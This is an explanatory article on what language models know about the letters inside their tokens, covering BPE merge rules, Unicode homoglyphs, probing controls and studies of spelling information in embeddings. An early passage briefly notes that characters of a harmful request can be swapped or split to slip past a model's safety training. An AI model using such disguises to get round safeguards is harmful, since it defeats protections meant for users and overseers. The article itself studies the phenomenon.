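# What language models know about the characters inside their tokens

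## Tokens, characters and glyphs

A large language model is a program that takes in text and predicts what comes next, one *token* at a time. A token is a chunk of text, often a whole word or part of one, that the model receives as a single number. A separate, fixed program called the *tokenizer* splits the text into tokens beforehand and turns the model's output numbers back into text afterwards. Only the tokenizer handles letters. If "book" is number 2,413 in the tokenizer's list, the model receives only 2,413, which doesn't indicate how the word is spelled.

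Language models still learn a good deal about spelling during training. *Sub-token knowledge* is what a model has learned about the characters inside a token. It is patchy, which became widely known when chatbots miscounted the r's in "strawberry". The gaps also matter for safety, because a person can swap or split the characters of a harmful request so that a human can still understand it but the model receives a series of numbers unlike those in most of its safety training.

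### How a tokenizer cuts text

*How Long Is a Piece of String?* (Roberts, Han and Albanie, 2026) describes the trade-off between splitting text into letters and splitting it into words. A tokenizer that works letter by letter needs only a short list of entries, but it produces long sequences in which each item carries little meaning ("c" means less than "car"). A tokenizer that works word by word produces short sequences, but it needs an enormous list that still has no entry for a new word. Most tokenizers compromise by using parts of words.

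The usual way to choose those parts is byte-pair encoding, which began in 1994 as a data compression method. Sennrich, Haddow and Birch (2015) adapted it to words in *Neural Machine Translation of Rare Words with Subword Units*. The procedure starts from single characters, counts every pair of neighbours in a large body of text, joins the most frequent pair into a new symbol, and then counts again. In an example from *What changes when you randomly choose BPE merge operations?* (2023), "ab" followed by "c" is the most common pair in one round, so the procedure records the rule "ab + c becomes abc" and replaces every such pair in the text. Each round adds one entry to the vocabulary, the list of all tokens, so the final size is the number of starting characters plus the number of rounds. The number of rounds is the only setting the designer has to choose.

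The product is a list of merge rules, in the order in which the procedure learned them. To cut new text, the tokenizer splits it into characters and runs down the list. Sato and Sasano (2026), in *How Do Language Models Acquire Character-Level Information?*, work through a made-up string, " abcd", with a space in front. Tokenizers of this family commonly write the space before a word as Ġ, so the string starts out as five symbols: Ġ, a, b, c, d. The rules that matter, in order of priority, are these:

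1. Ġ + a
2. b + c
3. c + d
4. Ġa + b
5. bc + d
6. Ġa + bc

Rule 1 joins the space to the a. Rule 2 joins b and c. Rule 3 requires a separate c and rule 4 a separate b, but rule 2 has already merged both, so neither rule applies. Rule 5 joins bc to d. Rule 6 requires a separate bc, which no longer exists, so the tokenizer stops with two tokens, Ġa and bcd.

Now swap rules 2 and 3, so that c + d outranks b + c, and leave everything else alone.

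| Step | b + c ranked higher | c + d ranked higher |
|---|---|---|
| Start | Ġ, a, b, c, d | Ġ, a, b, c, d |
| Ġ + a | Ġa, b, c, d | Ġa, b, c, d |
| The higher-ranked of the swapped rules | Ġa, bc, d | Ġa, b, cd |
| Ġa + b | no change | Ġab, cd |
| bc + d | Ġa, bcd | no change |
| Tokens | Ġa, bcd | Ġab, cd |

Both columns contain the same letters but share no tokens. A leading space also changes the tokens. Without it, the original list splits "abcd" into a and bcd, and a is a separate vocabulary entry from Ġa, with a different number.

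The order of the rules depends on pair frequencies in the text the tokenizer's makers used, so real tokenizers can split the same word differently. Roberts and colleagues count six tokens for "antidisestablishmentarianism" in GPT-5, five in Gemini and nine in the early Llama models.

### From a token's number to a prediction

The model uses a token's number only to look up a row in a table that has one row for every token in the vocabulary. That row is the *token embedding*, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers that represents the token at the model's input and is the same in every context. The rows start out random, and training adjusts them to improve the model's predictions. No step copies a token's spelling into its row, so if the row for "book" ends up containing information about the letter k, that is because the information, or something correlated with it, helped with prediction.

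Next comes a stack of layers. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the inner workings of models, set out the arithmetic for the transformer, the dominant design for language models. After each layer the model holds a new list of numbers for every token position, the *hidden state*. Each layer computes it by addition:

new hidden state = old hidden state + attention output + feed-forward output

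Attention brings in information from other positions, while the feed-forward block works on each position by itself. Each layer adds its output to the hidden state, so the hidden state at any depth is the original embedding plus the contributions of all the layers so far. The embedding of "bank" is the same in a sentence about rivers as in one about loans, but the hidden states above it differ because the layers have added information from the context.

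A second table, the unembedding, holds a list of weights for each token in the vocabulary. After the last layer, the model multiplies the final hidden state by each token's weights, number by number, and adds up the products to get that token's score. It converts the scores into probabilities, draws a token, appends it to the text and repeats the process.

A model's output also consists of tokens. To spell "book", it has to produce tokens for b, o, o and k, which are separate vocabulary entries with their own embeddings. Nothing in the design links them to the token "book". Each input position also holds a token, so the third letter of the word has no position of its own.

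### Latin a and Cyrillic а

Unicode, the international standard for text on computers, treats a character as an abstract unit of writing and assigns it a number, its *code point*. The Latin small letter a has the code point U+0061, and the Cyrillic small letter а, which Russian uses, has U+0430. A *glyph* is the drawn shape that a reader sees on the screen, and the font supplies it. Most fonts use identical glyphs for these two letters.

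Unicode deliberately encodes "characters, not glyphs", a principle set out in *General Structure*, a chapter of the Unicode Consortium's standard. Letters from different scripts get different code points even when they look and sound alike, while a single letter keeps the same code point however a font draws it. The Cyrillic п, for instance, has one code point, although its customary italic form differs between Russia and Serbia.

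*Homoglyphs* are characters that look the same but have different code points. *Unicode Security Mechanisms* (Unicode Consortium, 2026) gives the example of "paypal" and "pаypаl", where the second spelling has Cyrillic letters in place of both a's. Computers can easily tell the two strings apart, but people have difficulty. One visible sign can also consist of several code points. *Data interference* (Di Cristofaro, 2025) shows that the emoji of a face with spiral eyes is made up of a face with crossed-out eyes, an invisible joining character and a "dizzy" symbol.

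A tokenizer works on code points or the bytes that store them, not on glyphs, so a model that receives only text gets no picture of any letter. It also gets quite different tokens for the two spellings of "paypal". A rule that merges p with the Latin a doesn't apply to p followed by the Cyrillic a, so the disguised word is usually split into more tokens.

Bytes matter most for rare characters. Computers mostly store Unicode text in UTF-8, which uses one to four bytes per character. In Di Cristofaro's examples, A takes one byte, £ two, € three and the mathematical double-struck 𝔸 four. Unicode has room for 1,114,112 code points, far more than a vocabulary can hold, so most popular models include a token for every possible byte, as *Beyond Perplexity* (2026) explains. These tokens can spell any character, however obscure.

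Many current tokenizers apply the merging procedure to bytes from the start. In Devanagari, the script of Hindi, every letter takes three bytes. *BrahmicTokenizer-131K* (2026) explains that each letter becomes three tokens if the tokenizer's training text contained too little Hindi for the right merges to form. Other tokenizers merge characters and use bytes only for characters outside their starting list. According to *Sampling from Your Language Model One Byte at a Time* (2025), merge rules do not apply to these bytes, so the rare character stays split into bytes and also blocks merges between its neighbours. With either method, a token can be smaller than a character. With byte-level merging, a token can also begin or end in the middle of a character, and a model sometimes produces a sequence of bytes that doesn't form a valid character.

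### Probes and controls

Researchers cannot read a token's spelling directly from the several thousand numbers in an embedding or hidden state, so they train a *probe*, a small classifier that predicts a property of the token, such as its last letter, from those numbers. To find out whether embeddings carry information about the letter e, a researcher labels a few thousand tokens "contains e" or "does not", trains the probe on the embeddings of most of them, and tests it on the rest. The simplest kind, a linear probe, multiplies each number in the embedding by a learned weight, adds the results, and predicts "contains e" if the total passes a threshold. More elaborate probes are small neural networks.

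Even 90% accuracy may mean very little for a rare letter such as z, because a probe that always answered no would do at least as well. Using equal numbers of yes and no examples fixes this, but Sato and Sasano raise a subtler problem with token length. A ten-letter token is far more likely to contain an e than a three-letter one. Embeddings reflect length for reasons unrelated to spelling, because short words tend to be common function words, so a probe can beat chance using length alone. Sato and Sasano therefore match the lengths of the yes and no examples.

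Hewitt and Liang (2019) point out in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* that a powerful enough probe, given enough examples, can learn any task from a representation that preserves all the information in its input. A high score might then reflect little more than the probe's own learning.

Hence the need for a *control*, the score that a probe reaches without the information under test. Hewitt and Liang give every word a random label, which it keeps wherever it occurs, and train the same kind of probe on these labels. Only memorising can succeed here. The gap between the two scores is what they call selectivity:

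selectivity = accuracy on the real property − accuracy on the random labels

If a probe scored 90 on real labels and 88 on random ones, the result would show little more than the probe's ability to memorize labels. Scores of 90 and 55 would be much stronger evidence that the probe had found real information.

The random-label control is informative only when the same words appear in both the training and test data, as they do when researchers probe hidden states across running text. Each token, however, has only one embedding. If an embedding probe is tested only on tokens it was not trained on, memorised labels cannot help it, and its random-label score is at chance by construction. In that case, more informative controls are a probe trained on random numbers instead of embeddings, or one given only the token's length.

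Low scores are also hard to interpret. The information may be missing, or, as Barez and colleagues note, the probe may be too simple to extract it.

### Encoded is not the same as used

A property is *encoded* if a probe can read it from the model's internals, and *used* if it affects the model's answer. Probing can show that a property is encoded but not that it is used, a distinction that *What do your logits know?* (2026) calls well established. For example, a hidden state may contain information left over from earlier processing that no later layer uses.

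*Learning to Read Out* (2026) gives a geometric reason why encoded information can fail to reach the output. A probe and the model's own readout may read the hidden state along different directions. In a toy model, the final hidden state could have two numbers and be (1, 0) for tokens with an e and (−1, 0) for tokens without one. A probe that reads the first number is always right. If the model is asked whether the token contains an e, and its unembedding weights for "yes" and "no" differ only in the second number, by 1, then the difference between the two scores is 0 × 1 + 1 × 0 = 0 for tokens with an e. It is also 0 for tokens without one, so the model can do no better than chance, even though its final state encodes the answer. If the same mismatch occurred in an early layer, later layers could still move the information to a direction the readout uses.

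To test whether a model uses the information a probe finds, researchers have to interfere with the model. Amnesic probing subtracts the part of the hidden state that lies along the probe's direction, then lets the model continue. In the toy model this turns (1, 0) into (0, 0) and the answer stays the same, so the test gives no sign that the model uses the information. Activation patching transplants that part of the state from one input into another and checks whether the answer follows it. If the answer changes under either method, that is evidence of use, though a clumsy removal can also damage other information. If it doesn't change, the model may still use the information, because Barez and colleagues point out that it may be stored in a second place.

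Asking a model to spell something also tests whether it uses information about the letters. Accuracy well above chance shows that the model used some of this information, but wrong answers do not show that the information was absent.

### Five kinds of sub-token knowledge

Researchers measure several sorts of sub-token knowledge separately, and a model may do well on one and badly on another. For the token "book" they are:

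- Which letters it contains: b, o and k are in it, and e is not.
- Their order: the letters run b, o, o, k, which makes the word "book" rather than "kobo".
- Their number and position: there are four letters, and o fills the second and third places.
- Their shape: an o is round and looks like the Cyrillic о and a good deal like a zero.
- Their place on the page: the word begins at a certain column of its line, below certain characters in the line above.

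## Which letters a token contains

Two studies, from 2021 and 2022, established that token embeddings carry information about spelling. Both probed the embeddings rather than the hidden states because a token's spelling is the same in every context. The models were small by today's standards, and one set of main scores later turned out to be too high.

### Spelling a token from its embedding

Itzhak and Levy (2021), in *Models In a Spelling Bee*, built a probe called SpellingBee, which tries to spell a whole token from its embedding. The probe is a small language model whose vocabulary consists of single characters. Given the embedding of "cats", it assigns a probability to every possible first character. It then takes the embedding together with the c and does the same for the second character, and so on. The probability of the correct spelling is the product of the steps:

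P(c | e) × P(a | e, c) × P(t | e, c, a) × P(s | e, c, a, t)

Here e is the embedding of "cats", and P(a | e, c) is the probability that the second letter is a, given the embedding and a first letter of c. Training raises these probabilities for 32,000 tokens from the model's vocabulary and does not change the embeddings. In the test, the probe receives the embeddings of 1,000 other tokens and must spell each token using the letters it predicts as most probable.

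The SpellingBee probe spelled 31.8% of the held-out tokens exactly for RoBERTa-Large, a 2019 model trained to fill in hidden words, and 32.9% for GPT-2 Medium, which was trained to predict the next token. For AraBERT, an Arabic model, it reached 40.9%. As a control, Itzhak and Levy trained the same probe on random vectors, and it spelled no tokens correctly. Its wrong answers included "fomparing" and "tonversal", so it had still learned what English words tend to look like, but it had no way to tell which word to spell.

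If the test tokens are chosen purely at random, a probe can get some of them right by copying the spelling of similar words in its training data. Suppose "dog" is in the training data and "dogs" is in the test. The two words occur in similar sentences, so their embeddings are close together, and a probe that has memorised the spelling of "dog" can use it to spell "dogs". This would show only that embeddings group related words, which they would do even if they held no information about letters. Itzhak and Levy therefore removed from the training data the 20 tokens whose embeddings were most similar to that of each test token, and every token with the same dictionary form. For example, if "diving" was in the test, "diver" could not be in the training data.

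The scores fell by about half, to 17.7% for RoBERTa-Large and 16.5% for GPT-2, but were still far above the control's zero. These figures are more reliable than the earlier ones. If anything, the filter is too strict, because it removes some of the information being tested when two embeddings are similar partly because their tokens share letters.

Exact spelling is also a hard test, because a partly correct answer counts as a failure. For "Psychic" the probe produced "Syptanc", which has four of the word's six different letters. "Reed" became "Redd" and "metals" became "metrys", but "find" became "wive", which shares only the letter i. A more lenient measure scores the overlap in short runs of letters from 0 to 100. On this measure, the filtered scores were 34.8 for RoBERTa-Large and 35.2 for GPT-2, compared with 7.0 for random vectors.

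A low score on the probe doesn't show that an embedding lacks the letters. CharacterBERT computes each word's embedding from its letters, yet with the filter on, SpellingBee spelled only 12.9% of whole words from those embeddings, against 9.9% for the smaller RoBERTa-Base. But when Itzhak and Levy trained a set of embeddings only to spell, a fresh probe recovered 93.5% of held-out tokens. So the probe can recover a spelling that is stored plainly, and ordinary training evidently doesn't store it that plainly.

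### Asking about one letter at a time

Kaushal and Mahowald (2022), in *What do tokens know about their characters*, asked the easier question of whether a token contains a given letter. They trained a small neural network, called a probe, for each of the 26 letters. For each letter, they collected equal numbers of tokens with and without it, trained the probe on about 80% of them and tested it on the rest. They kept words with the same dictionary form on the same side of the split, which partly prevents a probe from succeeding by recognizing related words, such as "dogs" after training on "dog".

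They scored the probes by F1, which combines precision (the share of the yes answers that are right) with recall (the share of the tokens containing the letter that the probe finds):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

On a scale to 100, guessing scores about 50 here. These are the scores they published, next to those of the same kind of probe on random embeddings:

| Model | F1 | F1 on random embeddings |
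|---|---|---|
| GPT-J | 93.70 | 48.36 |
| RoBERTa | 86.41 | 47.33 |
| GPT-2 | 84.25 | 52.31 |
| BERT, with capitals | 78.50 | 47.08 |
| BERT, lower case only | 77.48 | 49.37 |
| GloVe | 67.57 | 49.57 |

GPT-J is an open model from 2021 with 6 billion parameters, while the GPT-2, RoBERTa and BERT versions have between 110 and 125 million. GloVe is older and much simpler. It is a table of word embeddings with no layers on top, computed from which words appear near each other. Even GloVe beats its control, which suggests that how people use a word is related to its letters. For instance, most English adverbs contain a y.

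In a harder test, Kaushal and Mahowald gave a probe the GPT-J embeddings of two tokens, such as "ome" and "some", and had it decide whether the first string occurs inside the second. The probe scored 86.56, compared with 70.03 on random embeddings. A probe can do fairly well even on random embeddings by learning which strings are common, because some strings, such as "en", occur inside many tokens and others, such as "emies", inside few. Letter information therefore accounts for about 17 points, a much smaller margin than for single letters.

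Kaushal and Mahowald tested other alphabets with Multilingual BART, a model trained on many languages. Cyrillic scored 81.37, Latin 80.95, Devanagari 78.61 and Arabic 76.37, with controls between 39 and 52. The finding is probably not limited to English, but this evidence is weaker because they could not reliably identify dictionary forms across so many languages. Related words could therefore appear in both the training and test sets, and filters for such words halved the score in Itzhak and Levy's experiment.

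In GPT-J, the rare letters J, W, X, Q and Z were the easiest to detect, all scoring above 93, and the vowels U, A, O and E were the hardest, scoring between 83 and 86. A letter's position in the token mattered little. The probes found 95.2% of first letters and 94.5% of second letters, and they stayed above chance even for letters ten or more places into a token.

The two studies found different effects of token frequency. Kaushal and Mahowald found that letters were, if anything, slightly easier to read from rare tokens, which is evidence against the idea that models learn spellings only for words that appear very often in their training data. Itzhak and Levy got more correct spellings from frequent tokens. But frequent tokens tend to be short, and short tokens are easier to spell in full, so this result may be due more to length than to frequency.

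### Why the scores were too high

The per-letter scores do not fit the headline figure. Kaushal and Mahowald describe 93.70 as GPT-J's average over all 26 letters, but four of those letters score at most 86. MW and JB, two researchers who sign a later LessWrong post on GPT-J with their initials, read the published graph as running from about 83 to 94. If the four vowels scored 86 and every other letter scored 94, the average would be

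(4 × 86 + 22 × 94) / 26 ≈ 92.8

Even this most generous reading gives an average below 93.70, and the true average must be much lower still, because the remaining letters were harder than the five rare ones. In a footnote, Sato and Sasano say that the published scores for GPT-J, GPT-2 and lower-case BERT are for the letter z alone. The arithmetic supports this, since z is one of the easiest letters and a score near 94 is about right for it. If a single mistake in averaging produced the whole table, the figures for RoBERTa and GloVe are also too high, and the comparison of scripts may be wrong for the same reason.

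Sato and Sasano then repeated the test for all the letters, and once more with the yes and no examples matched in length.

| Model | F1 published in 2022 | Accuracy, lengths not matched | Accuracy, lengths matched |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J | 93.70 | 88.0 | 84.0 |
| GPT-2 | 84.25 | 79.4 | 75.5 |
| BERT, lower case only | 77.48 | 69.1 | 67.1 |

GPT-J's score of 88.0 falls within the range of the per-letter scores from 2022, as a real average should. Matching the lengths lowers scores by another two to four points. Most of the drop therefore comes from averaging over all the letters, although the comparison is rough because Sato and Sasano measured accuracy instead of F1 and trained their probes somewhat differently.

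The corrected scores still support the main finding, since a guess would be right 50% of the time. But they are averages over tokens of very different lengths. For nanoGPT, a small model that Sato and Sasano trained themselves, the overall score was 66.7%. The probe was right 80.4% of the time for tokens of up to three letters, but only 62.3% of the time for tokens of seven letters or more, which make up 43% of that model's vocabulary. Kaushal and Mahowald found that accuracy also tended to be lower for longer tokens in GPT-J.

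### First-letter directions in GPT-J

MW and JB trained linear probes on GPT-J's embeddings and got F1 scores surprisingly close to those of Kaushal and Mahowald's neural networks. They tested on all 46,893 alphabetic tokens, including those used to train the probes, so memorisation may have inflated the scores, especially for rare letters. MW and JB acknowledge this and say they were interested in what GPT-J does with the directions the probes found.

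The weights of a linear probe (4,096 for GPT-J) define a direction in the same space as the embeddings. The more a token's embedding points along the direction from the probe for the letter S, the higher the probe's score for the token containing an s. Cosine similarity measures how closely the embedding and the probe direction align, from 1 for the same direction, through 0 for a right angle, to −1 for opposite directions.

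To test whether GPT-J uses such directions, MW and JB needed a question it could answer with a single token. Asking whether a word contains a certain letter didn't work, because GPT-J answered yes almost every time, even for words it could spell well enough to answer correctly. They switched to first letters, trained 26 new linear probes, and gave GPT-J two worked examples ("heaven" begins with H, "same" begins with S) followed by the word in question. GPT-J gave the correct letter for 96.7% of tokens. Picking the letter whose direction had the highest cosine similarity to the token's embedding gave the correct answer for 98.7%.

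That match is suggestive, but we would see the same match if GPT-J found first letters in an entirely different way. In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) trained a linear probe on BERT that could tell with 85% accuracy whether a word begins a phrase, compared with 59% for always giving the more common answer. They then removed every direction they could find that predicts this property, and BERT's accuracy at predicting words barely changed, going from 94.0% to 94.2%. The probe's accuracy was similar for detailed parts of speech, at 89.5%, but removing the directions that predict them cut word prediction accuracy from 94.1% to 12.3%. A probe can therefore predict two properties about equally well even when the model relies on only one of them at that stage.

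Removing part-of-speech information from BERT lowered its word prediction accuracy partly by doing general damage. When Elazar and colleagues removed the same number of random directions instead, accuracy fell to 56.5%. Only the further fall to 12.3%, when they removed the part-of-speech directions, is evidence that BERT used part of speech.

MW and JB intervened on GPT-J by subtracting the part of an embedding that lies along the direction for its own first letter:

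new embedding = old embedding − k × (part along the first-letter direction)

With k = 1 this removes the part exactly, and with k = 2 it reverses it. Removal can still leave the correct letter with the highest similarity. In a made-up example, the token "peace" has a similarity of 0.15 with the P direction, −0.02 with E, −0.04 with A, and lower values for all other letters. With k = 1 the similarity with P becomes 0, which is still the highest of the 26. With k = 2 it becomes −0.15, and E has the highest similarity (assuming the directions are at right angles, so that the other values hardly change). MW and JB found that most real tokens, like this example, have a positive similarity only with the correct first letter.

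| k | GPT-J names the right first letter | The closest direction is the right one |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (no change) | 96.7% | 98.7% |
| 1 (removed) | 94.5% | 74.4% |
| 2 (reversed) | 74.8% | 2.5% |

Reversing the direction made GPT-J give a wrong first letter for a quarter of the tokens. In 91% of these errors, it gave another letter of the same token, most often the second. For "hatred", GPT-J switched from H to A at k = 2, but it still defined the word as "a strong feeling of dislike or hostility" up to k = 10.

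MW and JB also took 100 tokens and added to each, in separate trials, the first-letter directions of three random letters. GPT-J gave the added letter as the token's first letter in 94% of the trials, and in 98% after they corrected for differences in the lengths of the probes' weight vectors. When they added the W direction to the token "bit", GPT-J gave W as the first letter and still defined the word as a binary digit. For other tokens the definitions became less accurate, and they mostly failed when the researchers added twice as much of the direction.

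*Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (2025) sets out four things to check before concluding that a model uses some information: a probe can find the information, the model does worse without it, the model does worse than after losing an equal amount of random information, and putting the information back restores performance. MW and JB's experiments satisfy the first two. They report no comparison with random directions for the first-letter answers, but the pattern of errors partly makes up for this, because random damage would not be expected to make GPT-J answer with the word's second letter. The addition test is good evidence that GPT-J uses these directions, because it goes further than restoring what was lost and produces a specific wrong answer chosen in advance.

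These directions can't be the whole mechanism, however. At k = 2, the closest direction was almost always the wrong one, yet GPT-J was right three times out of four. For "contact", it still answered C at k = 29, the largest value tried. The rest of the first-letter information may lie along other directions, since MW and JB subtracted only one per token. *A is for Absorption* (2024) later reported a related difficulty when examining sparse autoencoders, which break hidden states down into many separate features, on Google's Gemma models. Some features seemed to detect a particular first letter but didn't fire on certain tokens that begin with it, where another feature carried the information instead.

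### Differences between models

GPT-J and GPT-2 have the same vocabulary, so the 8.5-point gap between their length-matched scores can't come from the way their tokenizers split text. GPT-J is about 50 times the size of the GPT-2 version that Kaushal and Mahowald used, has longer embeddings, and was trained on different text. Any of these differences could explain the gap. Kaushal and Mahowald concluded that larger models do better.

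Results from newer models do not support this, at least for related properties. In *Character Information in Language Models*, Acharya, Rimal and colleagues (2026) probed 16 open models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. They put each word into a sentence unrelated to spelling and read the hidden states at the word's tokens. In all 16 models, a linear probe identified the word's first, last and most frequent letter better than a baseline given the word's length and which letters it contains. About 55% of the margin over the baseline was already present in the embedding for the first letter, and about 70 to 80% for the other two. None of the three margins grew reliably with model size.

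Acharya and colleagues note that their test held out whole words from training but not tokens, so a probe could learn to recognise the token for a particular word ending and then recognise it again in a new word. Part of the last-letter score may come from recognising these familiar tokens. They also did not test whether the models use the information the probes found.

Other results differ more sharply between models. In *Spelling-out is not Straightforward*, Hiraoka and Inui (2025) used probes to read a token's first letter from its embedding. Accuracy was over 80% for Llama 3, Gemma and Qwen2.5, but far lower for Amber, which has a much smaller vocabulary. Amber still got the first letter right over 94% of the time when asked to spell, so its later layers must supply the information that the probe could not find in the embedding. Linear probes worked for MW and JB and for Acharya and colleagues,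 but failed for Hiraoka and Inui, who had to use small neural networks. This may be due to differences between the models or in how the three groups chose their tokens and trained their probes.

The length-matched scores best indicate how much information an embedding holds about which letters are present. If the GPT-J probes classified each of the 26 letters as present in or absent from a token with 84% accuracy, about four classifications would be wrong. At BERT's 67.1%, eight or nine would be. The real error counts are probably somewhat lower, because these averages give more weight to common letters, which are harder to classify. An embedding therefore gives a fair but incomplete indication of which letters a token contains, and it is more reliable for a z than for an e and for short tokens than for long ones.

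## How models learn spelling they are never shown

The letter information that probes detect in embeddings must come from the training text and how the tokenizer splits it. Grammar, meaning, inconsistent splits and the tokenizer's merge rules all contribute. Researchers have isolated most of these sources by removing them one at a time.

### Grammar

About 12% of American English words contain a y, but 85% of adverbs do. To predict text, a model has to learn which tokens are adverbs, and it could guess from that alone that they contain a y. The four tokens that Kaushal and Mahowald's probe most confidently classified as containing a y were "lly", "selectively", "subtly" and "mechanically".

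To find out how far grammar goes by itself, they replaced the embeddings with grammatical labels and trained the same kind of probe on those. One set of labels came from spaCy, a standard language-processing program that marks parts of speech and names. The other came from a tagger that they trained on GPT-J's embeddings, which copes better with fragments of words and gives a probability for each label. The scores are F1, where guessing gives about 50:

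| Letter | spaCy labels | GPT-J tagger | Control |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 26 | 52.34 | 61.24 | 49.68 |
| s | 64.60 | 66.82 | 40.32 |
| y | 61.96 | 64.89 | 48.68 |
| b | 48.92 | 55.13 | 48.25 |
| q | 43.79 | 53.54 | 49.28 |

Grammar helps with s, which marks plurals and some verbs, and with y, but spaCy's labels don't help with b or q. GPT-J's full embeddings reached about 88% over all letters even on the corrected count, and did best on rare letters such as q. Grammar can therefore explain only a small part of what the embeddings contain. The tagger's scores may overstate that part, because the tagger computes its labels from the embeddings and could pass on other information too. That would explain why the tagger scores four points above the control on q, a letter with no grammatical role.

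### Words cut in several ways

The GPT tokenizer cuts closely related strings quite differently, as Kaushal and Mahowald show with "dictionary":

| Text | Tokens |
|---|---|
| "dictionary", no space before it | d + ictionary |
| "dictionary" after a space | one token |
| "dictionaries", no space before it | d + iction + aries |
| "dictionaries" after a space | diction (with its space) + aries |
| "dicionary", a misspelling | d + icion + ary |

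These five strings use eight different tokens. Kaushal and Mahowald estimate that, in a sixth of the Pile, a large open collection of training text, a long word like this one is split into tokens in over 200 different ways, counting variants and misspellings. A model could learn separately that each of these sequences means roughly the same thing, but learning the letters is more general because it also covers splits that never appeared in training.

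If models learn about letters from the different ways a word is cut into tokens, they should learn more when the cuts vary more. Kaushal and Mahowald trained six sets of word embeddings on 1.1 billion characters of text, using an older method that predicts a word from its neighbours and has no layers on top. For four of the sets, each word had a fixed probability of being cut at random into other valid tokens instead of in the standard way. "Schematics" is normally cut into sche + mat + ics, but it could become schema + tics or schematic + s.

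| Tokens | Share of words cut at random | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Whole words | – | 60.55 |
| GPT-J's tokenizer | 0% | 63.23 |
| GPT-J's tokenizer | 5% | 66.00 |
| GPT-J's tokenizer | 10% | 65.64 |
| GPT-J's tokenizer | 20% | 64.23 |
| GPT-J's tokenizer | 50% | 62.33 |

A little variety in how text was cut into tokens raised the score, but a lot lowered it. Kaushal and Mahowald think the decline is due to the small amount of text, since more kinds of cut leave fewer examples of each token. The gain was under three points but held up across repeated runs. This result shows that varied cuts can teach a model letters, but not how much they taught GPT-J.

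### Training on scrambled text

Sato and Sasano could be more precise because they trained whole language models. They altered a 10-billion-token sample of English web text to remove a suspected source of letter information, then trained their small nanoGPT model on it from scratch. They then ran the length-matched probe, for which chance accuracy is 50%.

One alteration replaced every letter with a random one each time it occurred. "She dreams she is dreaming" might become "Xwe kmdawa dmj ie dkjrumez", in which the two occurrences of "she" no longer match. Only the spaces, capitals and word lengths survive. The other alteration replaced each word with the same scrambled version throughout, so that "she" became, say, "wij" everywhere. This preserves grammar and meaning but removes their connection to spelling, so "dreams" and "dreaming" still occur in similar sentences but no longer look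 alike.

| Training text | Subword tokens | Whole words as tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary English | 66.7% | 61.2% |
| Consistent substitution | 53.8% | 50.0% |
| Scrambled letters | 58.2% | 50.0% |

When words are never split, the only clue to a word's letters is how people use the word. Substitution breaks the link between usage and spelling, so the probe does no better than chance.

With subwords, the probe still scored 58.2% on gibberish, where Sato and Sasano had expected about 50%, so some letter information must come from the tokenizer. The score was lower on the substituted text, even though that text has more structure. A likely reason is that a substituted word always has the same spelling, so common words become single tokens, as they do in English. Gibberish words hardly ever recur, so the tokenizer has to split most of them, and each split provides some information about their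 letters.

### How a merge rule leaks letters

In the earlier example of " abcd", the order of the merge rules determined where the text was split. A high-ranking rule b + c joins the two letters almost everywhere they meet, so a token beginning with c rarely follows a token ending in b. Without this rule, in random text with 26 equally common letters, a c would follow a token ending in b about one time in 26.

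This shortage affects every token that ends in b. Tokens that end in other letters have their own shortages, which depend on how their pairs rank. A model trained to predict the next token does better if it lowers the probability of c-tokens after all b-tokens, which it can do by giving the embeddings of b-tokens a shared component. A probe can then use that component to detect the letter b, although the model was never shown how the tokens are spelled.

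Sato and Sasano tested this with a tokenizer they designed. Its 36,556 tokens were every string of one to three lower-case letters, with and without a leading space. They shuffled the priorities of the merge rules so that the rules reflected nothing about English. With scrambled text cut by this tokenizer as the training data, the probe scored 62.4%. They then replaced each token in the cut text with a random one of the same length, keeping any leading space. This removed the patterns in token order, and the score fell to 50.1%.

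The results for individual positions fit the explanation. This tokenizer always joined the space to a word's first letter before it applied any other rule, so that letter could never merge with the next letter first. The probe scored 49.8% on the first letter and 90.6% on the third letter of tokens with a leading space, which lies right at the cut. Sato and Sasano also counted the letter pairs on either side of each cut and found that low-ranking pairs were more common there.

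### Fixed cuts and English spelling

English restricts which letters can follow which. "Tch" comes after a short vowel, as in "catch", and "ck" hardly ever begins a word. So one piece of a word is a clue to the letters in the next. To measure this without any merge rules, Sato and Sasano cut ordinary English every three letters, so that "enterprise" became "ent", "erp", "ris" and "e".

| Tokenizer | Word-initial pieces | Later pieces |
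|---|---|---|
| Fixed three-letter cuts | 50.1% | 80.3% |
| Learned merge rules, tokens of up to three letters | 75.3% | 86.2% |

They attribute the 30-point gap in the upper row to spelling restrictions, reasoning that the preceding piece limits which letters a later piece can contain, while a word-initial piece has no piece before it. They attribute the 25 points that learned merge rules add at the start of a word to the leak described above.

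The 80.3% is good evidence that spelling restrictions teach letters. The 50.1% is harder to explain than Sato and Sasano suggest, because restrictions work in both directions. If the first piece ends in q, the next nearly always begins with u, and this should affect the first piece's embedding, as the merge rules did in the designed tokenizer. Word use should also have helped a little, since it raised the result for whole-word tokens to 61.2%.

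### Word endings and meaning

The whole-word model was not trained on words split into smaller tokens, so its 11 points above chance must come from links between a word's letters and how the word is used. Sato and Sasano looked for two kinds of link.

To test the role of grammatical endings, Sato and Sasano trained models on text with the endings stripped. Lemmatization, which turns "walked" into "walk" and "books" into "book", lowered the score from the whole-word model's 61.2% to 58.2%. Stemming, which also removes endings such as -ly, -ful and -tion, lowered it to 57.3%. The size of these drops is uncertain because they also describe training a subword tokenizer on the stripped text. If these models used that tokenizer, the right comparison would be the subword model's 66.7%.

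The other kind is a link between sound and meaning. "Slip", "slide" and "slope" all relate to sliding, and "grab", "grasp" and "grip" to holding, so their embeddings may lie close together. A probe for l could learn to recognise the "sl" group rather than the letter. Sato and Sasano prevented this by splitting the words by the letter before the target, so that a probe tested on "sl" words had trained only on words where l follows something else. Accuracy fell to 57.3%, and to 57.8% when they split by the letter after the target.

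Each of these clues accounts for roughly a third or less of the 11 points. Their contributions can't simply be added up because the clues overlap. For example, "ly" is both a grammatical ending and a pair of letters.

All these runs used a small model and English text from a single source. Larger models may use other clues, since GPT-J scored 84.0% on the same length-matched test.

### Text that spells words out

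The web also contains spelling lessons, rhyming dictionaries, crossword lists, alphabetical indexes, and misspellings followed by corrections. Sato and Sasano acknowledge that their experiments do not rule out such text as a source of spelling knowledge. Scrambling destroys this text, so it cannot explain the leak from merge rules, but it could have contributed to any score on ordinary English.

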